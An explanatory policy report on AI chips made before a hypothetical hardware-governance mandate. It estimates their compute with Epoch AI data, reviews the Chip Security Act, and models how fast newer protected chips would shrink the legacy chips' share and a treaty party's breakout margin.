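# AI chips made before a governance mandate: how much breakout compute they supply and how that changes over time

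## What a breakout is and why chips made before a mandate matter

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large blocks of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Companies use accelerators to train AI models and to run them for users. The most capable models need so many of these chips that several groups have proposed international agreements to restrain AI development by controlling the hardware. One recurring idea is a mandate requiring every new accelerator above some performance level to carry governance features, which are hardware or firmware functions that let an outside party verify or limit what the chip does or where it is.

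No government has adopted such a mandate. If governments did, most accelerators shipped before the date it took effect, the cutover, would lack the required features. Those older accelerators are legacy chips, and the ones with the features are protected chips. A party that abandoned the agreement could start using its legacy chips immediately. The danger depends on how much computing capacity those chips have and how long that capacity stays useful as newer, protected chips accumulate.

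Large AI projects need many chips because a single chip would take too long. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. One H100 would take roughly 400 years to do that much work, while 10,000 of them, connected closely enough to share results, would take about two weeks. Frontier training compute doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Since chips differ in speed, analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents, which the research group Epoch AI measures by peak 8-bit operations per second.

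### How an agreement would use governance features

One example of a possible agreement is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

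Inspectors can do much of this without governance features on the chips if the host country lets them in, but such features would reduce the access inspectors need. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two main uses for these features, verification and operating licences.

In verification, the chip runs a workload inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip then uses a secret key to sign a statement about the workload, such as the number of operations it took. The outside party checks the signature and learns the total without seeing the model or the training data. With an operating licence, a security module on the chip checks for a licence that a regulator or the manufacturer renews periodically,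 and the chip slows down or stops if the licence lapses. In one scheme Ansari describes, a GPU with a lapsed licence would drop to 1% of its performance.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. As with the other two functions, the check's reliability depends on how well the chip's key is protected, because an owner who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place.

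### Breakout time, detection time and the margin between them

A breakout is a party's move, open or secret, to build AI that the agreement forbids. Breakout time runs from the start of that move until the party has the forbidden capability. Detection time runs from the same point until other parties know about the move. Breakout time minus detection time is the breakout margin, the time the others have left to respond.

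Suppose a forbidden system takes 1.2 million H100-equivalent-months of computing, and a party holds 200,000 H100-equivalents of legacy chips. Its breakout time is six months. If the other parties find out after four months, they have a margin of two months to respond. If the party holds 400,000 H100-equivalents, its breakout time falls to three months and the margin to minus one month, meaning the others learn of the project a month after it has succeeded. If the party withdraws openly, detection time is close to zero and the others have almost the whole breakout time to respond. These numbers are invented, and real projects do not speed up in exact proportion to their chips.

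If the first party instead has 200,000 H100-equivalents of protected chips and needs five months to defeat their protective features, its breakout time becomes eleven months and the margin becomes seven months. Defeating these features at scale may be much harder than this example assumes. Ansari judges it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a back door planted during design or manufacturing that spreads through a whole production run.

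Legacy chips don't require this step, because they have no licence or meter to tamper with. An agreement can still put cameras and inspectors around them, which helps against secret cheating. It helps much less against open withdrawal, since a government can send the inspectors home and start training the same day.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips under control, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two remain feasible even if the compute needed for a violation keeps shrinking. They are confident about monitored chips partly because they exclude legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security. The paper leaves open whether devices outside the chip, such as power and network monitors, might cover those. Existing chips that nobody finds are enough to violate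 an agreement once their combined compute passes the threshold.

The nearest published counterpart to the breakout margin is Gan's "response window", the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing while both sides pause, so a cheater who starts later takes less time to reach the frozen frontier. A rival that begins six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheats two years in. Cooperation can no longer be sustained after month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.89 months. Gan presents these illustrative inputs as a scenario rather than an estimate.

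Gan's growth equation treats all installed compute as one pool, but a mandate would split it into chips with the required features and legacy chips without them. If the features held, a cheater could use only the legacy chips, whose supply stops growing at the cutover, and Gan's clock would run more slowly or even backwards. This is a mandate's main appeal for anyone who wants an agreement to last, but it depends on the legacy supply being small enough, or aging fast enough, to stop mattering.

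*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses "compliance-locked" chips, which give technical assurance once the parties have tracked down chip factories and perhaps older AI clusters. It predicts that any non-compliant data centres "will soon become useless" after that. This could take anywhere from a year or two to most of a decade, depending on the quantities involved.

### What current chips can already do

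CNAS found in early 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the functions that on-chip governance needs. Nvidia's H100 is the best-documented case. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at manufacture. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can produce a signed report of its state for a remote party. It also has counters that record operations, memory accesses, power draw and traffic to other chips.

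Nvidia built these functions for cloud customers who want protection from one another and from the cloud operator. Under an agreement between rival states, they would have to withstand the chip's owner, who can examine the hardware in a laboratory with a government budget. The H100 has clear gaps against such an opponent. Its counters are accessible through firmware and exist for debugging. Its trusted execution environment, as Ansari describes it, covers one GPU at a time, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands; Nvidia has said that a later generation will remove that limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find it unclear how well Nvidia secured the secret key, and consider existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states.

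Whether a chip counts as legacy depends on what the mandate requires. If it required only a rough location check, a firmware update might make many recent chips compliant. If it required tamper-resistant metering of every training run, every accelerator on sale in December 2026 would be a legacy chip, despite any security functions it has. A chip can also become legacy after it is sold, if its security features turn out to be flawed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such flaws could force the replacement of millions of expensive chips. Those chips would lack effective protection until they were replaced.

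### The law in December 2026

The US Congress has come close to requiring a limited governance feature. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Tom Cotton's Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser text by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*), a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

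The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical reading by a blogger without legal training, quotes the wording and points out that location pings are only one of about four ways to comply, and periodic on-site audits are another. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allows a US-headquartered company to comply by periodically certifying that all its chips are accounted for.

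In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether the technical option is practical, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

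Since the summer, supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Their description fits the Act, although they do not name it. The House had not yet voted.

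Even if Congress passes the provision this month, a one-year deadline would fall in late 2027, and the resulting requirement would still be much narrower than a mandate. The committee's text covers exports, not chips in American data centres, and it deals only with where a chip is, not what it computes. Exporters could comply through audits, without changing the hardware. Nearly all the chips it covers would therefore still be legacy chips under an agreement that limited training.

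### How ready the features are, and the earliest cutover

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026. The top step, "currently deployable", includes physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud providers' records and export controls. All of them work from outside the chip, so they also work on legacy chips. The functions that would make a chip protected got lower ratings.

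| Feature | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal timing, in software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term: needs engineering, no basic research |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D: no working prototype |
| Workload attestation | Prove facts about a training run without revealing the model | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and remote disablement | Stop a chip that lacks a valid licence | Requires R&D |
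| Approval by several governments | Block a training run until all required parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so classified or internal company work could be more advanced. The gap in the ratings is still a problem for treaty drafters, because metering and off-switches are among the features a treaty most needs.

Published lead times suggest roughly when a cutover could come. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequately secure hardware. According to Ansari, they allowed a further 4 years for the new chips to spread widely enough. Ansari rounds the total to between 6 and 8 or more years. Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to saturate the world's stock. They assume strong political will, which may partly explain their shorter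 estimate. A secure processor added alongside existing chips might take 1 to 3 years.

Only development has to come before the cutover, since protected chips spread afterward. If serious development started in December 2026, the 2024 estimate would put the earliest cutover between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, with wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also sees a limit on how late a mandate can come. A mandate is enforceable because very few companies can make advanced chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that leverage erodes sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

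Waiting for better features lets more legacy chips accumulate. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year until the cutover, an 18-month wait would leave about 4 times today's capacity in legacy chips, and a 4-year wait about 39 times. Growth may well slow before then, but an early mandate with modest features could easily work better than a late one with excellent features. CNAS proposes a staged rollout along these lines, starting with firmware licences, then moving to chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally to chips that resist it. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is a good enough standard where inspectors can visit, much as in nuclear safeguards.

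The reference case is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every chip shipped after the cutover is protected, sets legacy capacity at the cutover to 1, and has total capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's model. After one year, total capacity is 2.5 and the legacy share (legacy capacity divided by the capacity of all accelerators) has fallen from 100% to 40%.

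Apart from any that failed or went out of use, the legacy chips can do as much work at the end of that year as on the day of the cutover, and a party planning a breakout cares about that absolute amount. A falling share makes a breakout harder only if the frontier has advanced enough that less of the old capacity is frontier-relevant, meaning able to contribute usefully to AI near the most capable level of its day. The transition period lasts as long as legacy chips offer a faster breakout than any other route, including an attack on the protected chips.

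## How much compute the existing chips hold

The reference case sets legacy capacity at the cutover to 1, which would represent roughly 50 million H100-equivalents if a mandate took effect at the end of December 2026. No manufacturer publishes a full count of its accelerators, so the figure comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, extrapolated by a year.

Epoch AI's first total for AI chip sales, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It was published on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, but it relied on Nvidia accounts that ran only to October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the level of a year earlier.

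Two later findings help update that total. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Growth at that rate would add about 33 million in 2026, raising the total from 20 million to 53 million. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that would raise the total to 52 million. Both findings draw on the same sales data, so their agreement is little evidence that the data are right. In May, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which gives a range of 40 to 60 million.

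The breakout examples in the previous section used 200,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. The world's stock is more than a hundred times larger than either. Nobody could link all of it together, but if it could run as one system at 40% of peak speed, it would perform the 10^25 operations in the EU's threshold in about four minutes. The stock would still be large if the estimate were off by ten million H100-equivalents.

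### How Epoch gets from revenue to chips

Nvidia is the largest seller, and Epoch AI estimates its sales in four steps:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing, and remove the 1 to 5% that probably comes from software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors.
3. Divide each type's revenue by an estimated price per chip.
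4. Multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Most of the Blackwell chips sold were B200s. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia received between $33,000 and $42,000 for each, with a middle value of about $37,000. Dividing $11 billion by $37,000 gives about 297,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's Blackwell sales come to roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents. The low price would give 333,000 chips and the high price 262,000, so the price assumption alone changes the result by about 12% either way.

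Price is hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, and large customers get discounts. For most quarters the second step is also less certain than in this example, since Nvidia does not regularly report revenue by chip.

Other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI revenue in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. TPUs have no public price, so Epoch estimates one from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500.

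*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts its AMD estimate from the company's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it relies on outside estimates of 2025 output, which range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). It uses a figure of about 800,000, partly because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail than the other sources.

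### How well the method holds up

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

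The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, 6.84 million against 7 million. They cancel less well in computing capacity, because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 Hoppers. Huang's figures imply about 11.6 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's imply 10.7 million, about 7% less. The true gap may be smaller if some of the missing Blackwells were weaker versions.

The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks because Epoch AI had already used Huang's statement when choosing its prices. According to its change log, in January 2026 Epoch fixed a software error that had inflated Nvidia's prices. The corrected estimate of Hoppers was higher than the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly. The Blackwell estimate, which was 15% too low, is more informative.

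Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was less accurate. Epoch inferred from satellite images and other evidence that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but cut its estimate in March after Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. In January, Epoch also raised its estimate of the capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, because it now thought that Google had moved to faster models sooner.

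Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most individual estimates a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The world total should be less uncertain, because Nvidia dominates it and has disclosed the most. The Trainium2 correction was large for Amazon but removed only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents from the total.

### The stock by maker and generation

The table below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026, using the lower Trainium2 figure. Sales for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments by maker. The Blackwell and Hopper figures assume that Nvidia's October mix of chips held until December.

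| Maker | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 | Share | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 million | 67% | Blackwell 8.6 million, Hopper 4.7 million, A100 generation 0.3 million |
| Google | 3.8 million | 18% | TPU v6e, over 2 million |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 6% | MI300X, about 0.7 million |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 6% | Trainium2, 0.9 million |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 3% | Ascend 910C, 0.5 million |

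The total, 20.5 million, fits Epoch's figure of about 20 million.

The chips sold since then are mostly newer models. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is only starting to arrive, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. Google's growth has been faster. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is twice the previous quarter's capacity and more than half of all TPU capacity sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

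If the total is now about 50 million, chips sold in 2026 make up about three-fifths of it. The Hopper generation, whose security functions are the best documented, makes up less than a tenth, so a firmware update that brought every H100 into compliance would leave most of the legacy stock unchanged.

### Chips sold, capacity and chips in use

In July 2026 the New York Times, as quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, cited Epoch in reporting that data centres held about 20 million AI chips. This is a count of chips, and is easy to confuse with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which measure computing power. The two figures match because the average accelerator sold up to then happened to be about as fast as an H100, with many slower chips offsetting a smaller number of faster ones.

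Chip models differ widely in capacity. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s, a chip it weakened to meet US export rules for China, and together they had the capacity of 220,000 H100s. The 940,000 B300s it had sold by then had the capacity of 2.4 million. As faster chips made up more of sales, total capacity in H100-equivalents rose above the number of chips, and by mid-2026 it had probably reached about 33 million. Breakout time depends on this capacity, while the number of chips matters to inspectors who have to find and tag every device.

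Some of that capacity is not yet running, because Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and buyers need time to connect them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, according to Epoch AI. With a six-month delay, the figure falls to 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, but Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would lengthen the gap between sale and use. At the end of 2026, about 42 million of the 53 million sold would be running with a three-month delay, or 33 million with a six-month delay.

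A party planning an immediate breakout could use only the chips that were already running. Idle chips are still legacy chips, though, and a chip stored in a warehouse draws no power that might reveal it. For an agreement that has to account for every legacy chip, cumulative sales are therefore a better starting point than the number of chips running.

Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but so far this hardly affects its total. The chips it counts from before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so even if all of them had been scrapped, today's stock would be only about 3% smaller than Epoch's total.

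### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for most other makers. The missing years add little to the total because sales were much smaller then. The Nvidia sales it counts for 2022 come to about 0.27 million H100-equivalents, roughly half a percent of the present stock. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but notes that both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

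Smaller Chinese makers are a more serious gap. Epoch AI has added one of them, Cambricon, but not the rest. If the uncounted makers had together sold as much capacity as Huawei by the end of 2025, the world total would rise by only 0.7 million, or about 3%. About a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI, which would be 2 million of the 20 million. An extra 0.7 million would raise China's stock by a third. Including it could therefore shorten the estimated breakout time of one of the most important parties to an agreement.

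Gaming GPUs are the largest omission by number of devices. Whether to count them depends on the performance threshold a mandate sets. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips that meet a threshold just below Nvidia's A100, and describes this as including anything at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. The best gaming cards meet this threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of the H100's 8-bit speed, so an illustrative 20 million cards like it would add nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the present stock. But most of these cards sit one to a machine in people's homes, with much less memory than an H100 and no fast connection to one another. A government would find it far easier to take over a few data centres than millions of home computers.

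None of these omissions is likely to move the world total outside the range of 40 to 60 million. The choice of unit could matter more. Peak speed is a better guide to training a model than to running one, which depends more on memory and on the links between chips. Newer designs have improved these faster than peak speed. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how useful the older chips are for running agents.

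### What later cutovers would leave

The illustrative projections below start from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and assume that no chip made before the cutover has the required features. Total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year in the middle column, as in the reference case, and triples every year in the high column, as it did in 2025. The low column assumes that yearly spending on chips stays at its 2026 level and that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI.

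| Cutover at the end of | Flat spending | 2.5-fold growth | Threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| 2027 | 90 million | 125 million | 150 million |
| 2028 | 140 million | 310 million | 450 million |
| 2029 | 205 million | 780 million | 1,350 million |

Changing the starting count to 40 or 60 million would change every figure by about a fifth. By 2029 the gap between the columns is much larger than that, so the growth rate matters far more than the accuracy of today's count.

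At least one supplier's plans for 2027 fit the middle column. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, and that its chief executive, Hock Tan, raised the possibility of the AI business doubling in 2027. If revenue doubled and each dollar bought 30% more computing, there would be about 2.6 times as much new capacity.

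The middle and high columns look much less reliable after 2027. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and says rapid growth after that is not guaranteed. Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the first 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly twice that with the rest of the data centre included. At the B300's rated power, the chips in the middle column would need about 70 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 430 gigawatts at the end of 2029. Future chips will do more computation per watt, but only a very large improvement would make the column's 2029 figure plausible.

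By mid-2028, the earliest cutover that CNAS's development times allow, the legacy stock would be about 200 million H100-equivalents in the middle case and still about 115 million if spending had not grown since 2026.

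## How new protected chips shrink the old chips' share

Once a mandate takes effect, factories ship only protected chips, so the stock of legacy chips stops growing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, argues on this basis that governance can work without reaching every chip, as long as it covers "the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem." It accepts that a significant fraction of the world's compute would stay ungoverned during a long transition. How quickly that fraction shrinks depends mainly on how fast the industry grows.

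Suppose total capacity is 1 at the cutover and grows by a factor G every year, so that after t years it is G^t. If no legacy chips fail and nobody makes more of them, legacy capacity is still 1, and therefore:

legacy share after t years = 1 / G^t

In the reference case, G is 2.5, so the old chips' share falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two, 6.4% after three and 2.6% after four. It halves about every nine months and drops below 10% after two and a half years.

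Legacy capacity stays constant in this calculation. If the cutover came at the end of 2026, the same roughly 50 million H100-equivalents of legacy chips would exist four years later, when they would be 2.6% of the total.

The old chips' share affects what a party loses by leaving, because other governments could refuse to renew the licences on its protected chips. A country with the world's average mix of chips would keep 40% of its computing power if it left after one year, but only 6.4% after three. Its old chips would then have to run both the breakout project and any ordinary work the country could not give up.

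### How fast capacity has been growing

Epoch AI's estimates of the growth rate fell during 2026. Its January data showed average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October estimate from Juniewicz and You was about 2.5-fold a year, but it starts in 2024 and so leaves out 2023. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year as companies bought H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

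The lower figure is a better guide to a future cutover, because the 2023 surge started from a very small base. It is also close to the 2.6-fold growth Li found over the latest year. An older forecast by AI 2027 had the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from chip efficiency and 1.65 from production. After three years, the legacy share would be 9% at AI 2027's rate and 3% at Epoch's earlier rate. Whether rapid growth continues at all matters more than the differences between these estimates.

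There are reasons to doubt that additions will grow 2.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, buyers would have to increase their spending by about 90% a year to reach that rate. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that pace, additions would grow 2.2-fold a year, and even that becomes hard to sustain when spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

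The legacy share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which implies that the legacy share shrinks much faster for that kind of work. If that rate continued, the share would be 22% after one year and 5% after two.

Legacy chips' share falls more slowly when measured by number of devices than by computing capacity, because part of the growth in capacity comes from faster chips. The computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose only about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the number of chips in the world grew 1.65-fold a year, legacy chips would still be 22% of all devices after three years, and inspectors' work would get little easier.

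### Why sales and the stock can grow at different rates

Epoch fitted both its 3.3-fold and its 2.5-fold trends to the capacity sold each quarter. The legacy share depends on the stock, the total capacity sold so far. The stock grows at the same rate as quarterly sales only if growth has been steady for a long time.

In the reference case, the stock rises from 1 to 2.5 in the first year and to 6.25 in the second. The additions are 1.5 and 3.75, so they also grow 2.5-fold. In general, a stock S that grows by a factor G each year gains (G − 1) × S in one year and (G − 1) × G × S in the next, which is G times as much.

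Growth has been less regular over the past three years. Chips sold before 2024 totaled about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to a further 5.3 million in 2024, so the stock grew about fourfold that year. It tripled in 2025, when additions grew 2.7-fold, and the extrapolation to 53 million implies growth of about 2.6-fold in 2026. The stock grew faster than additions throughout this period because, after the 2023 surge, it was still small compared with what companies were buying. The two growth rates are now almost equal, so 2.5 is a reasonable value of G for the stock as well.

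If growth in chip sales slows, growth in the stock of chips slows more gradually. Suppose the stock grew 2.5-fold in the year before the cutover, from 0.4 to 1, so additions were 0.6. If additions then grow only 1.5-fold a year, they will be 0.9, 1.35 and about 2. The stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and the legacy share after three years is 19%. If the stock itself had grown 1.5-fold a year from the start, the share would be 30%. A forecast that "compute growth will slow to 1.5-fold" could refer to either additions or the stock.

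### Slower growth, capped production and a halt

The table shows illustrative legacy shares for several growth paths. All of them assume a clean cutover and no failures.

| Path after the cutover | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year (reference case) | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Flat spending, 30% more computing per dollar each year | 56% | 36% | 24% | 17% |
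| Stock grows 1.5-fold a year | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| Constant additions of 0.6 a year | 63% | 45% | 36% | 29% |
| Production halt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With constant additions, factories keep shipping as much capacity each year as they did in the year before the cutover. The total after three years is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, and the legacy share is 1 / 2.8, or about 36%. The share falls fairly quickly at first and then more slowly, because the same 0.6 is a smaller fraction of a larger stock each year. It takes 15 years to reach 10%, compared with two and a half in the reference case.

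New chips stop diluting the old chips' share while production is halted. If production stopped for two years and 2.5-fold annual growth then resumed, the old chips' share four years after the cutover would be 16% instead of 2.6%.

A treaty meant to slow AI might well limit chip production, since fewer chips mean less AI of every kind. But the tighter the limit, the longer legacy chips remain a large part of the world's compute. If a mandate took effect on the same day as a complete halt in production, it would achieve nothing, because there would be no new chips with the required features. Verification would depend on inspectors and on equipment outside the chips for as long as the halt lasted.

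A cap does have an advantage if the features turn out to be weak. After three years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would have 15.6 times its cutover capacity. If a flaw let owners bypass the features on every chip, all of that capacity would be available for a breakout. With constant additions, the total would be 2.8 times cutover capacity, and with a halt it would stay at cutover capacity.

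The downside of a cap also depends on whether the agreement freezes the frontier. Under a freeze, dilution gives parties more to lose by leaving but does little to slow a breakout, so a cap has a smaller downside. If the agreement lets the frontier advance under supervision, a cap prolongs the transition period.

Drafters could avoid much of the conflict by letting companies install new protected chips only as they hand over old ones. Total capacity would stay at 1 while the legacy share shrank. At an output of 0.6 a year, replacing all the old chips would take about 20 months.

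### Cutovers that leak

The calculations so far assume that every chip shipped after the cutover is protected, but chipmakers cannot switch all production at once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch made of thousands of small circuits spread through each chip. Manufacturers would have to build it into a new design and could not add it to finished chips. Regulators might also let companies sell chips that were already in production.

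Suppose half of the capacity shipped in the first year lacks the features. In the reference case the world adds 1.5 that year. Half of that, 0.75, is legacy, so the legacy stock rises from 1 to 1.75. The legacy share is 1.75 / 2.5 = 70% after one year and 1.75 / 6.25 = 28% after two, compared with 40% and 16% for a clean cutover.

Nvidia's last change of generation suggests that old designs can keep selling for some time after new ones arrive. Epoch AI's estimates imply that in the first four quarters of Blackwell sales, which began in the last quarter of 2024, about half of the chips Nvidia sold were still Hoppers, including the weakened H20. Because Hoppers are slower, they made up only about a fifth of the computing capacity sold. According to Epoch AI's notes on Nvidia, the transition was "nearly complete" by April 2025, with Blackwell at about 70% of revenue, but sales of the H100 and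 H200 rose in the following quarter.

If a fifth of first-year capacity leaked, the legacy share would be 52% after one year and 21% after two. The share could fall faster if the mandate banned old designs outright. It could also fall more slowly, because Nvidia's customers wanted Blackwells for their speed, while few buyers would pay extra for a chip that other governments can switch off.

It is more dangerous for a small share of new capacity to lack the features every year than for a large share to lack them for only one year. If a fraction f of each year's additions lacks the features, legacy capacity after t years is 1 + f × (G^t − 1) times its starting level, where G is the annual growth factor of total capacity. The legacy share can never fall below f, and the legacy stock keeps growing with the industry. If f were 10%, the legacy stock would grow almost fivefold in four years.

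Such a leak could come from a single manufacturer outside the agreement. Huawei's chips make up about 3.5% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025. If Huawei kept that share and ignored the mandate, the legacy stock would double in a little under four years, even if the other 96.5% of new capacity was protected. Most of the added chips would probably be in China, so the effect on China's breakout time could be far greater than one would expect from the worldwide figure.

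### What a delay costs

Each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock by G, which is growth of about 8% a month in the reference case. After a late cutover, the legacy share falls along the same curve, but the decline starts later and the legacy stock is larger. The share falls to 40% one year after the cutover whether the legacy stock is 50 million or 125 million H100-equivalents.

The next table compares leaks and a delay, counting years from the originally planned cutover date. It uses the reference case's growth rate throughout.

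| Cutover | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Legacy capacity after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and on time | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 1 |
| Half of the first year's additions leak | 70% | 28% | 11% | 4.5% | 1.75 |
| 3.5% of additions leak every year | 42% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 2.3 |
| Clean but one year late | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.5 |
| 10% of additions leak every year | 46% | 24% | 16% | 12% | 4.8 |

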